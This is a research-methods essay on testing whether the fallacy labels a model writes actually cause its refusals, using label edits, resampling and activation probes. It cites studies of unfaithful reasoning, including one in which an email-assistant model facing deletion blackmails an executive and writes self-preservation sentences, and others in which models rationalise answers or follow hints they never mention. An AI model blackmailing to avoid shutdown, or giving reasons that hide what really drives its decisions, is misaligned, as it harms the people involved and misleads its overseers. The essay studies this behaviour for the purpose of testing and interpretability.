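Deleting the argument raised this model's refusals from 100 to 124. Label edits make it possible to separate the part of that effect that goes through the label. Suppose the model writes "none" for every request without an argument. The tester then has three results for the same 200 acts:

| Argument | Label | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | "None" | 124 |
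| Fallacious | Set to "none" | 90 |
| Fallacious | The model's own | 100 |

With the label fixed at "none", adding the argument lowers refusals by 34, or 17 percentage points. Letting the model write its own labels raises them again by 10, or 5 points, which leaves the 12-point fall from the previous section. In this example, the user's argument lowers refusals directly, and writing the label reverses less than a third of that drop.

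This division assumes that the model treats an inserted "none" like one it wrote itself, which it may not do.

### Refusals that survive the edit

If the model still refuses after the tester replaces its label with "none", the label may have had no effect, but three other explanations are possible.

One is that the request gave the model more than one sufficient reason to refuse. Suppose a model refuses whenever the expense is private and also whenever it has named a fallacy:

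| Label set to | Private dinner | Train ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Fallacy | Refuses | Refuses |
| "None" | Refuses | Helps |

In the private dinner case, this model looks exactly like one that ignores its labels. The train ticket case removes the other reason to refuse and shows that the label alone can produce a refusal.

Some evidence suggests that refusals can have more than one source. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) regenerated, suppressed or fixed the reasoning of reasoning models and attributed their refusals to two signals.

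Borderline requests, such as a claim for a dinner where one of the six guests was a client, help here as they did in the test that deleted the argument. They also make a small effect easier to see. If naming a fallacy always raises the log-odds of refusal by 0.4, the refusal rate rises from 50% to 60% on a borderline request, but only from 98% to 98.7% on a blatant one.

The model may also have recognised the fallacy again, because deleting the label leaves the user's argument in the request. If it writes "everyone doing it doesn't make it acceptable" after an inserted "none", the fallacy may well have contributed to the refusal even though the label didn't. Moving the decision slot to just after the label stops the model from writing such a sentence before it decides, but it can still recognise the fallacy and use it in the decision.

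Finally, the model may have disregarded the inserted label because it was false. The request plainly contains the common-practice argument, so "none" is not very believable. The edit is therefore a weak test of a model that checks its own text and corrects mistakes, since a false label may have no effect on such a model even if its own, correct labels normally do. Replacing the label with "slippery slope" has the same weakness, and a paraphrase avoids it only because it keeps the label's meaning.

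### Decisions that change after the edit

A changed decision is easier to interpret because, random variation aside, something about the inserted text must have caused it. But the model might be following text that it would never have written. If it writes "appeal to common practice" in all of a thousand attempts at the dinner request, its behaviour after "none" shows how it responds to a false statement in its reply. This is useful if, for example, an operator wants to correct labels by hand, but it is much weaker evidence of how the model's own labels affect its decisions.

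Models may be able to tell their own text from text someone else wrote for them. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that language models trained further after pretraining recognise and react to their own output. One of its experiments tells the model there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of its reply, and has it look for signs such as an abrupt change of style. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks eight models afterwards whether any of their earlier text came from somebody else.

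Testers can apply the second approach to labels by asking the model whether it wrote the label, which is its own in half the cases and edited in the rest. If its answers are no better than chance, it probably didn't treat the edited labels as foreign, although it might have noticed something that it doesn't report. Testers have to ask this separately, after the decision, because a warning about inserted text could change how the model uses the label.

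Another experiment suggests that text edits can overstate how much a model relies on what it writes. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave small Qwen3 models puzzles that required looking up two to six invented facts in a row and writing down each step. When they replaced a written step with a different one, Qwen3-4B gave the answer implied by the new step 88.2% of the time. When they left the text alone and replaced only the model's internal activations at that step with those from a run in which the step was different, it gave the answer implied by that other step 76.9% of the time.

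On matched cases, the text edit produced the implied answer 11.4 points more often than the internal change. Only the text edit produced it in 111 cases, and only the internal change did in 14. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane suggest that a model may reread its edited text and follow it, and they recommend treating results from text edits as upper bounds. But their internal method may miss real effects. When they used it on the underlying fact in the prompt, which the model clearly needed, the answer changed in only 83% of cases, so some of the 11.4-point difference could come from the method's limits.

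A tester can check whether the model merely obeys a fallacy label by inserting the label into requests that contain no argument. Suppose "appeal to common practice" raises refusals by 10 points both when the user has appealed to common practice and when the user has only asked for help with the form. The model is then reacting to a phrase that sounds like criticism, whether or not it describes the request. If the increase is 10 points with the argument and close to zero without it, the label has an effect only when the argument it describes is present, which is much closer to what a reader would assume.

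Inserted labels are most informative when the model could plausibly have written them. For some requests, the model names the fallacy on one attempt and writes "none" on the next. Because the model has produced both labels itself, the problems of an implausible "none" and of inserting text the model wouldn't have written are smaller for these requests.

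## Sampling many labels for the same request

If a model sometimes names the fallacy and sometimes writes "none" for the same request, the tester can collect many replies to that request and compare the decisions that follow each label. This method, called resampling, doesn't require the tester to insert either label.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the effect of a sentence inserted into a model's reasoning depends on whether the model would have written it at that point. In the main scenario, a reasoning model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. In some replies, it blackmails him. The researchers added sentences to its chain of thought that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. Sentences written by hand, by other models or by the same model in other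 replies changed the blackmail rate very little. Sentences with the same kinds of meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases ended the blackmail entirely.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's puzzle results suggested that text edits overstate how much a model relies on what it writes, but here the edits understated it. A tester therefore can't correct the result of a label edit by assuming it errs in a known direction.

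### Why chance makes the comparison fair

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe sampling as a causal model. At each step, the network turns the text so far into a probability for every possible next token. A sampler then picks one token using random numbers that don't depend on the prompt. For a reply that starts with the label, this gives

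*L* = *f*(*R*, *U*₁)

*D* = *g*(*R*, *L*, *U*₂)

where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the random numbers behind the label and the decision. They are independent of each other and of the request.

Across different requests, a common cause such as the words "private dinner" can make labels and decisions agree. But when the tester repeats one request, those words are present every time. They set the probability of each label, while *U*₁ alone determines which label a particular reply gets, and *U*₁ can affect the decision only through the label. So for a fixed request *r*,

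P(refuse | *R* = *r*, *L* = *l*) = P(refuse | *R* = *r*, do(*L* = *l*))

The left side is a proportion that the tester can count in ordinary replies, and the right side is the causal quantity. The sampler picks the label at random, as a coin toss assigns treatment in a randomised trial. The two sides are therefore equal even if the label and the decision have unrecorded common causes. They are equal even if the model has in effect decided before it writes anything, because that decision also depends only on the request.

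The tester should calculate the difference in refusal rates between labels separately for each request, then average the differences. Pooling replies to different requests would bring back the misleading gap in the earlier example of explicit and subtle requests, where the refusal rate for any single request is the same after either label.

The argument also fails if the model reasons before it writes the label, because its chain of thought varies between replies and can affect both the label and the decision. In a study of hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues found that the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99% of the time but had very little effect on it, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. A tester should turn the reasoning off, or fix one chain of thought and sample many labels after it. If a provider allows neither, testers can't use whole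 replies from that model for this comparison. If the reasoning is off, resampling works even where the provider doesn't let testers write the start of a reply.

We can't tell from refusal rates what would have happened in a particular reply if its label had been different. Chatzi and colleagues estimate this by changing a token and reusing the random numbers from the original reply. Their answer depends on an assumption about how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens, because several mechanisms can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactual replies. Comparing refusal rates doesn't require that assumption.

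### Five labels and five decisions after each

Suppose two models each write five differently worded labels for the same request. The tester has each model make five decisions after each label and counts the refusals.

| | Refusals out of five after each label | Refusal rate | Standard deviation, all 25 decisions | Average standard deviation within a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 60% | 0.49 | 0 |
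| Model B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 60% | 0.49 | 0.49 |

With a refusal counted as 1 and compliance as 0, the standard deviation of all 25 decisions is √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49 for both models. In Model A, the decisions after any one label are all the same, so fixing the label removes the variation. In Model B, fixing the label removes none of it. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) divides exactly into two parts:

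total variance = average variance within labels + variance between the labels' refusal rates

Model A: 0.24 = 0 + 0.24

Model B: 0.24 = 0.24 + 0

Real counts would be less tidy. For example, a model like B might well produce 2, 4, 3, 4, 2. But chance would hardly ever produce A's results. If every decision had a 60% chance of being a refusal, regardless of the label, all five groups would be unanimous about five times in a million.

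Something in the text of A's labels therefore affects its decisions, but the table doesn't show what. Suppose the three labels followed by refusals name the fallacy and the other two say there is none. This is weaker evidence that naming the fallacy matters than 25 decisions would suggest, because the test has only five labels. If some unrelated detail of the wording had determined each decision, the two "none" labels would still be the two followed by compliance one time in ten.

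More labels are therefore usually worth more than more decisions per label. With *m* labels and *n* decisions after each, the variance of the estimated refusal rate is

(variance between labels) / *m* + (variance within labels) / *mn*

For Model A, 25 decisions spread over five labels give a standard error of 0.22, while 25 decisions spread over 25 labels give 0.10. For Model B, the standard error is 0.10 either way. The tester needs at least two decisions after each label to distinguish the models, but rarely needs many more. Macar and colleagues made a similar choice in their hiring study. They collected 500 chains of thought for each version of a CV, resampled only once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of sentences with similar meanings.

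### Fixing the whole chain of thought

Yamaguchi and colleagues applied this nested design to refusals, sampling whole chains of thought instead of labels. Their main dataset contains 1,946 harmful or borderline requests, and they added 500 borderline ones for this analysis. Each of four open models wrote five chains of thought per request and five answers after each chain. GPT-OSS-20B scored every answer, including its own, from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help). The table shows the standard deviation of these scores, averaged over requests.

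| Model | All answers to a request | Answers after the same chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

These averages exaggerate the effect of the chain. Suppose 24 of the 25 answers to a request score 0 and one scores 1. The standard deviation is 0.20 over all the answers but averages only 0.08 within chains, even though one differing answer is no evidence that the chain matters. Requests like this could account for a drop as large as Qwen3-8B's, but not GPT-OSS-20B's. A tester can measure how much of a drop is an artefact by randomly shuffling the answers among the chains and repeating the calculation.

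Individual requests are more convincing. When asked to explain identity theft, the distilled Llama model produced five chains of thought. The ten answers after each chain all had the same score, which was 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 for the five chains. This is the pattern of Model A, and all four models showed it on some requests.

Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could make its decision in the chain of thought and still reach the same one every time. A low standard deviation over all answers therefore doesn't mean that the chain of thought has no effect. GPT-OSS-20B refuses so consistently that most requests don't reveal whether its reasoning affects the decision.

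Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, ran a similar test on four models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B, with eight chains per request and eight answers after each. They also cut the chains short and measured how evenly answers from the same starting text split, on a scale where 1 means an even split. The average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the chain, whereas coin tosses would average 0.875. The outcome was therefore mostly fixed early, but this figure alone doesn't show whether the request or the opening of the chain fixed it.

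### Finding the sentence that settles the outcome

To find where in the chain a decision forms, Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a method from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*. The original method measures the effect of one sentence on a final answer:

1. Cut the chain of thought just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times, writing a new sentence in its place.
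2. Cut the chain just after the sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. Discard the continuations from the first step in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one, as judged by a program that compares meanings.
4. Compare the final answers in the two sets.

The filter in the third step matters for labels because a model may write the same label again. Suppose "appeal to common practice" raises the refusal rate by 50 points over "none", but a model asked to write its label again names the same fallacy 80% of the time and writes "none" the other 20%. Without the filter, the measured effect would be only 10 points.

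Bogdan and colleagues tested the method on ten maths problems that a distilled model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. In its 13th sentence, it turned to converting the number to decimal, and from there it usually reached the right answer, 19. When the researchers made the model answer immediately after each sentence, they missed the importance of the 13th, because its benefit depended on the calculations that followed. A fallacy label could work the same way, by leading the model to examine the request more closely before it decides.

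Yamaguchi and colleagues kept the first sentence of a chain, then the first two, and so on, and sampled ten continuations from each point. For each model, they chose 32 requests because the outcome varied widely between chains but hardly at all within them. In the distilled Llama model, most of the variation disappeared within the first few sentences, often after the first. In GPT-OSS-20B, it faded gradually over the chain. The two models differ in size as well as training, so the comparison can't show why their patterns differ. The gradual pattern doesn't contradict Ri and colleagues' finding of early decisions, because Ri and colleagues tested a broad set of requests, while Yamaguchi and colleagues selected the ones on which the chain made the most difference.

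Ri and colleagues also measured whether a change of mind in the text changes the outcome. They looked for points where a chain swung from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse, and sampled 100 answers from before and after each swing. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect. In about three quarters of cases, at least 95% of the answers already went one way before the swing. Of the swings that did have a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the outcome in the direction the text implied. A consideration that sounds decisive in the text is therefore usually not decisive, and identifying the exceptions requires a test.

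### Stated reasons that come back

A model may restate a removed idea a few sentences later, which hides the effect of removing it. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea stayed away, then compared outcomes with and without it. In all four models, the easiest sentences to remove were those about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." They took only about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome, even though they look like an explanation of the blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect.

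The self-preservation sentences therefore behaved much like post-hoc labels. Macar and colleagues don't treat this as definitive evidence about the models' motives, partly because their method examines only text. The result also comes from one scenario.

Their filter can also bias the comparison when applied to fallacy labels. Suppose a tester compares refusals after "appeal to common practice" with refusals after "none", but discards every "none" reply in which the model later names the fallacy anyway. The discarded replies may be the ones most likely to end in refusal. The remaining replies are no longer a random sample, and the label's effect will look larger than it is. A tester can first report the result for all replies, as the effect of writing the label, and give the filtered result separately.

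### Openings with nearly the same meaning

Yamaguchi and colleagues then took opening sentences from the distilled Llama model's chains of thought and sampled 15 continuations from each. They also gave the same sentences to the distilled Qwen model, which was trained on text from the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average compliance scores for three pairs of openings.

| Request | Opening (shortened) | Llama | Qwen |
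|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Identity theft | "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Hoax website | "the user is asking me to create a hoax website" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hoax website | "I need to create a hoax website" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Eco-terrorism | "someone is asking to outline a plan" | 0.00 | 0.07 |
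| Eco-terrorism | "I've been given this task to outline a plan" | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues print openings for six requests. Nine of these openings state that someone or the user "is asking" for something, and none of the nine scored above 0.07 on the Llama model. Openings that took up the task in the first person usually scored higher.

None of the six sentences gives a reason to refuse or to help. The refusals after "someone is asking" depend on that sentence, but a reader couldn't learn from it why the model refused. The paired sentences do differ slightly in meaning, because one presents the request as somebody else's and the other as the model's own job. But "I've been given this task" also acknowledges that somebody asked, and the model still complied after it.

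*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that changing just the opening word, for example from "Okay" to "To", greatly altered the length and accuracy of models' answers to maths problems.

### An effect of wording or an effect of meaning

A label can therefore cause a refusal without the named fallacy having anything to do with it. Suppose a model usually writes "The user appeals to common practice" when it finds a flaw and "No flaw" when it doesn't. Resampling shows that it refuses 70% of the time after one and 40% after the other. The 30-point difference is a genuine causal effect of the label. But one label also mentions the user, and the other doesn't. To separate the two features, the tester collects decisions after all four combinations:

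| | Mentions the user | Doesn't mention the user |
|---|---|---|
| Names the fallacy | "The user appeals to common practice": 70% | "Appeal to common practice": 42% |
| Denies a flaw | "The user's argument has no flaw": 68% | "No flaw": 40% |

Naming the fallacy adds two points in either column, and mentioning the user adds 28 in either row. The label affects the decision, but it isn't faithful if the reply implies that the flaw was an important reason for refusing.

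Social scientists face the same problem when they use texts as treatments. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) gives the example of an experiment in which people read descriptions of a political candidate, some of which mention military service. A description can mention it in many ways. The researchers can assign whole descriptions at random, but they need a further assumption to infer the effect of the military service itself. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) adds that altering one feature of a text usually changes related ones, which random assignment doesn't prevent. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes between the treatment of assigning a text from a certain category and that of changing the category's meaning while holding the text's other attributes fixed.

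Testing fallacy labels therefore requires several paraphrases of each label, with and without the fallacy. The meaning is probably responsible if every way of naming the fallacy raises refusals by about the same amount over a matching denial, while the wording is probably responsible if the effect vanishes or reverses with some paraphrases.

If the model words its labels freely, resampling will produce many paraphrases, which people or another model can group by meaning without seeing the decisions. If the model picks from a fixed list, every label for a given fallacy has the same wording, so resampling cannot separate the effect of wording from that of meaning. The tester then has to insert paraphrases by hand, which has the drawbacks of any inserted text.

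Text next to the label can cause the effect too. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested a model on 150 commonsense questions whose worked solutions ended with a step stating the answer. Corrupting that final step cut accuracy from 82% to 29%, but corrupting the reasoning step before it made no difference. This is another reason to keep verdicts out of the label.

Text can also carry an influence without mentioning its source. Macar and colleagues selected chains of thought that a model had written after seeing a professor's hint about the answer but that never mentioned the hint. They then added these chains, one sentence at a time, to the same questions without the hint. The more of the chain they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Similarly, a summary of the request written just before the label could carry the influence of the user's argument without repeating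 it, so the tester should keep such text out of the label or hold it constant.

### Requests that always get the same label

Resampling can't estimate the label's effect on a request for which the model always writes the same label. A low temperature makes this more common by concentrating the choice on the most probable token. Many systems also drop unlikely tokens altogether, as Chatzi and colleagues explain. Under top-p sampling, the sampler keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold, which Yamaguchi and colleagues set at 0.95. If the model gave the first token of "appeal to common practice" a probability of 97% and "none" 3%, a sampler with that threshold would never choose "none", however many replies the tester collected.

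Sampling the label at a higher temperature and the decision at the normal one produces more varied labels. The comparison stays fair because the label is still chosen at random. But the model would seldom or never write the extra labels in normal use, so the method starts to lose its advantage over inserted text.

When the second label is rare, the tester can save effort by sampling only the short labels first and the decisions afterwards. If "none" appears in 5% of replies, about ten of 200 labels should be "none". If the system can resume a reply after the label, the tester then continues from equal numbers of replies with each label.

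The requests that produce both labels are atypical. Their arguments are probably hard for the model to classify, and a label may affect the decision to refuse more in those cases than when the flaw is obvious. If only 30 of 200 improper requests produce both labels, the estimate applies only to those 30, and the tester should report that number next to the effect.

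## Looking inside the model for a decision made before the label

If a model writes "appeal to common practice" in all 200 replies to the dinner request and refuses every time, resampling can't show whether the refusals depend on the label or only on the request. With an open model, a tester can look in the activations for signs of a decision made before the label.

### Activations and probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, each list has 4,096 entries. A probe is a simple classifier that takes one such list and predicts something about the model, such as whether it will refuse. The usual choice is a logistic regression:

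P(refuse | *h*) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, the tester saves *h* for many requests, lets the model finish each reply, records whether it refused, and finds the weights that best predict whether the model refuses.

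With 4,096 weights and a few hundred requests, a probe can fit its training data perfectly even if the activations contain nothing relevant, so the tester has to score it on requests that weren't used in training. All versions of a request, with and without the argument, should be in the same set, either training or test. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

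Even a high probe score on held-out requests needs a baseline, such as the score of a classifier that uses only the request's text. Before the model writes anything, its activations depend only on the prompt, so this classifier might do just as well by detecting words such as "private dinner". In that case, the probe's score shows little more than that the request looks like one the model would refuse.

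### Predictions before and after the label

The tester turns off any chain of thought and uses one probe at the last token before the label and another just after it. The tester then checks how well the early probe predicts the decision to refuse, and how much the prediction changes after the label.

Even a perfect early probe can't know which label the sampler will pick. The best it can do is average over the labels the model might write:

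P(refuse | *R* = *r*) = Σ P(*L* = *l* | *R* = *r*) × P(refuse | *R* = *r*, *L* = *l*)

where the sum runs over the possible labels *l*. The table applies this to four invented cases.

| Case | Replies with a fallacy label | Refused after a fallacy label | Refused after "none" | Best prediction before the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline request, label matters | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Borderline request, label has no effect | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
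| Blatant request, label matters | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Blatant request, label has no effect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the borderline request, the prediction moves from 60% to 90% or 30% if the label matters, and stays at 60% if it doesn't. On the blatant request, the early probe predicts a refusal with certainty whether or not the label matters, so the label never changes the prediction, even when it causes every refusal. In that case, the request determines the label and the label determines the decision, so the request is enough to predict the outcome.

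Predicting a decision before the model writes the label therefore doesn't show that the label has no effect on it. The model in the third row would comply after "none", but it never writes "none" on this request, so only a label edit would show that its decision depends on the label. On borderline requests, the tester can check the probes against the refusal rates from resampling, which are better evidence than a probe's estimates.

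### Refusals predicted from the first token

Ri and colleagues tested whether refusals themselves can be predicted early. Four open reasoning models each answered 2,500 harmful and 6,750 benign requests, and the combined votes of four safety classifiers determined which answers counted as refusals. A probe on the activations at the first token of the chain of thought predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, depending on the model. With the harmful and benign requests pooled, the range was 0.90 to 0.97. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end.

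As a control, Ri and colleagues trained a classifier on the first word each model generated. It did little better than chance, so the opening word does not reveal the outcome. A classifier that reads the request would be a more demanding baseline. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the probe's success reflects a decision and how much reflects requests whose outcome is easy to guess.

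They also compared each model's usual decision with and without a chain of thought. The decision was the same on 70% to 97% of requests, so on most of them the model didn't need the reasoning to reach it. The reasoning may still matter on the rest. When Yamaguchi and colleagues fixed the chain of thought, outcomes varied much less, so the prompt alone had not settled every decision. *Beyond a Single Direction* likewise reports that the written reasoning helped sustain refusal in one model.

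### Answers computed before the reasoning

Most work on early decisions uses questions with short answers. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) places its probe at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. The method averages the activations for questions that the model later answers "yes", does the same for "no", and takes the difference as a direction. It then scores held-out questions by how closely their activations align with this direction. The researchers randomise which answer is option A for each question, so the probe has to predict the answer rather than the letter.

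A similar experiment on Gemma-2 9B, an older model, used four yes-or-no tasks, including whether a sentence about sports is plausible and whether a social interaction is acceptable. Probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on every task except logical deduction. The reasoning may still have determined the answer, just as a student who knows an exam answer on sight may still derive it properly and write down the result.

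To test whether the early answer affected the final one, the experimenters shifted the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote its reasoning. Larger shifts changed the answer more often. GPT-4 then sorted 69 replies to the sports questions. In 34 of them, the model stated true facts but gave an answer that didn't follow from them. In 31, it stated false facts that supported the answer, for example that a bicycle kick is a common way to score in basketball. The shift may have altered the model's factual knowledge as well as its answer, although random damage would be unlikely to produce so many falsehoods that fitted the conclusion.

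Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a model's choice to call an external tool or not, which is closer to the choice to comply or refuse. A linear probe could predict the choice with high confidence, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Pushing the activations reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new choice. Similarly, a model that is already likely to refuse may name a fallacy because the format requires one and a criticism fits the refusal that follows.

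How early a model's answer becomes predictable seems to depend on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes on DeepSeek-R1 could predict its answers to general-knowledge questions better than chance while the model was still processing the question. On much harder science questions, the answer became predictable far more gradually, though some of this difference may be because the probes were trained on the general-knowledge questions. This suggests that tests of refusals should include many borderline requests, because the model may already have decided to refuse a blatantly improper one before it names a fallacy.

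### Predicting when a hint will change the answer

The work nearest to rationalisation is by Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*. Like the hint experiments described earlier, theirs compares a model's answers to a question with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply attributed to the model, or a tag in the prompt marking one option as correct. They sorted the replies into three groups:

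- **Motivated:** the model switched to the hinted option.
- **Aligned:** it chose the hinted option with or without the hint.
- **Resistant:** it kept its own, different answer.

Motivated and aligned replies end in the same answer, so a reader who sees only the hinted version must use the reasoning to tell them apart. To make this harder, Mirtaheri and Belkin removed chains of thought that mentioned the expert or the tag. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. For three of the sets, they developed the probes on 3,200 questions and tested them on 800 others. For the fourth, they used 800 and 200.

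Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes separated motivated replies from all others with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82. At that point, they also separated motivated from aligned replies about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the whole chain of thought and the answer. Probes applied at the end of the chain did better than GPT-5-nano, by a clear margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama.

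The comparison is weaker evidence against written reasoning than it seems, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled examples of the same kind of hint, while GPT-5-nano, a small model, had only written instructions. A probe might also succeed by detecting uncertainty rather than a decision to give in, since a model that is unsure of an answer is probably easier to sway. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open which features their probes use and whether those features help cause the behaviour.

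They also trained probes to identify which option the hint had favoured. In one layer of Qwen, with the expert hint and general-knowledge questions, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain of thought, fell in the middle to about the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. The hint evidently became relevant again as the model neared its answer, although the text never mentioned it.

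But the probes could also identify the hint at the end of the chain when the model had *not* followed it. Information can therefore be present in the activations without determining the answer. If a probe finds "everyone in my team does it" in the activations just before a refusal, that doesn't show the argument contributed to the refusal.

### Refusal scores that fall at the last moment

A model's state can also change after an apparent early decision. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on 256 examples to predict refusals from the activations at the last token. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it to every token of the reasoning that models wrote in response to harmful requests, and called its output the refusal score.

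In models that often complied with harmful requests, the score rose during the reasoning and levelled off at about the same value as in better-aligned models. It then fell abruptly over the last few tokens, which mark the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no such drop, and in some of them the score rose at the end.

Recognising a problem during the reasoning therefore does not necessarily lead to a refusal. A tester who applied a probe only at the fallacy label might predict a refusal and miss a later fall in the probe's reading. Testers can avoid this by taking readings at several points between the label and the decision slot and comparing them with the model's decision.

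It is less clear that the plateau represents the intention to refuse that Yin and colleagues describe. In the probe's training data, the refusals came from a set of harmful requests and the other replies came from ordinary conversations. A probe that detected only harmful subject matter would have passed the same test. If the probe worked this way, the models detected the harm throughout but never decided to refuse.

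*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model's activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while those at the end of the fixed text that follows it in the prompt cluster by whether the model refuses. The two groupings are not always strongly correlated.

The invented model from the agreement table shows how misleading this can be. It refused 100 of 200 improper requests and 8 of 100 proper ones. A probe that detected only impropriety would predict refusal for every improper request and compliance for every proper one. It would correctly predict 100 of the 108 refusals (93%) and 92 of the 192 compliances (48%), for an average of 70%. The probe would seem to predict the decision moderately well, even though it would do no better than chance among the improper requests alone.

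A tester should therefore score the probe separately on improper and proper requests. The training set should contain many improper requests that the model helps with and many proper ones that it refuses. Even then, the probe may respond to how blatant a request is, so the groups should be as alike as possible.

### Detecting the next word instead of the decision

Just before a model writes a word, its activations must contain what it needs to produce that word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, measured how misleading this can make a probe's results. Their models solved artificial puzzles with several named candidates. The researchers looked at the token just before the reasoning first mentioned a wrong candidate, in cases where the right one had not yet appeared. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict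 the final answer.

On Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, against 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. The final answer became easy to predict only when the model was about to write it. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion and 85.7% one token before.

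This pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about general-knowledge questions and the researchers used a different kind of probe. The final answer was then much easier to predict than the next mention. The model, the task and the probe all changed at once, so Han, Kim and Jeon can't say which change caused the reversal.

The early probe sits just before the fallacy label, where the risk of detecting the coming label instead of the decision is greatest. In the agreement table, the label and the decision agreed in 160 of 200 improper requests, so a probe that detected only the coming label would still predict 80% of the decisions. The tester can train one probe for the label and another for the decision at the same token, then look at the 40 replies where the label and the decision disagree. In 30 of those, the model named a fallacy and then helped. If the decision probe mostly predicts refusals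 in those 30, it is probably picking up the label.

A late probe has the opposite problem, because the label is already in the text. As *Why2Speak* (2026) warns, activations taken after an explanation may contain information copied from it, so they can't show that the stated reason existed beforehand. A jump in the prediction after the label is therefore informative only if it matches a jump in actual refusals. (*Why2Speak* also found a model whose decision to act or abstain formed late in its reasoning, another sign that early decisions are not the rule everywhere.)

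A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence. Han, Kim and Jeon found that a more complex probe failed to learn the next mention reliably on the same puzzles, although the simpler probe had predicted it almost perfectly. A tester can check whether a probe is sensitive enough by adding an artificial signal to the activations and seeing whether the probe detects it. Han, Kim and Jeon did this for the final answer, and their probe detected the signal at a tenth of its full strength. A natural signal could still take a form that the probe misses.

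### Steps that contribute little to the answer

If a model has largely settled its answer, some of the steps it writes afterwards may contribute nothing. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call these steps decorative, as opposed to "true-thinking" steps, which affect the answer. They point out that changing a step to see whether the answer changes can miss a step that does contribute. For example, when a model checks an earlier calculation, either the calculation or the check may be enough to support the answer, so corrupting only the check may not change it.

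Their score therefore combines two tests. Let *s* be a step and *C* the steps before it, with an apostrophe marking a version in which the researchers have slightly altered the numbers. *P* is the model's confidence in its answer when it has to respond straight after the step:

score = ½ ( |*P*(*C*, *s*) − *P*(*C*, *s′*)| + |*P*(*C′*, *s*) − *P*(*C′*, *s′*)| )

The first difference shows whether the step is needed when the earlier steps are intact, and the second shows whether it can support the answer when they are not. On problems from AIME, a maths competition, the average score for a Qwen-2.5 model was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7. High- and low-scoring steps were mixed in the same chain. About 12% of the steps in which the model appeared to check its own work scored below 0.005.

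These figures probably overstate how much of the reasoning is decorative. Early in a hard problem, the model can't yet give the right answer, so its confidence in that answer may be close to zero whether or not the step is correct. An essential step would then get a low score because its benefit comes later. Bogdan and colleagues missed the turning point in the binary-digits problem this way when they made the model answer at once. Later steps did score higher on average.

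For labels, borderline requests serve as the second test because they weaken the other reasons to refuse. A tester should keep the sign of the effect, because this score does not distinguish a step that raises confidence from one that lowers it.

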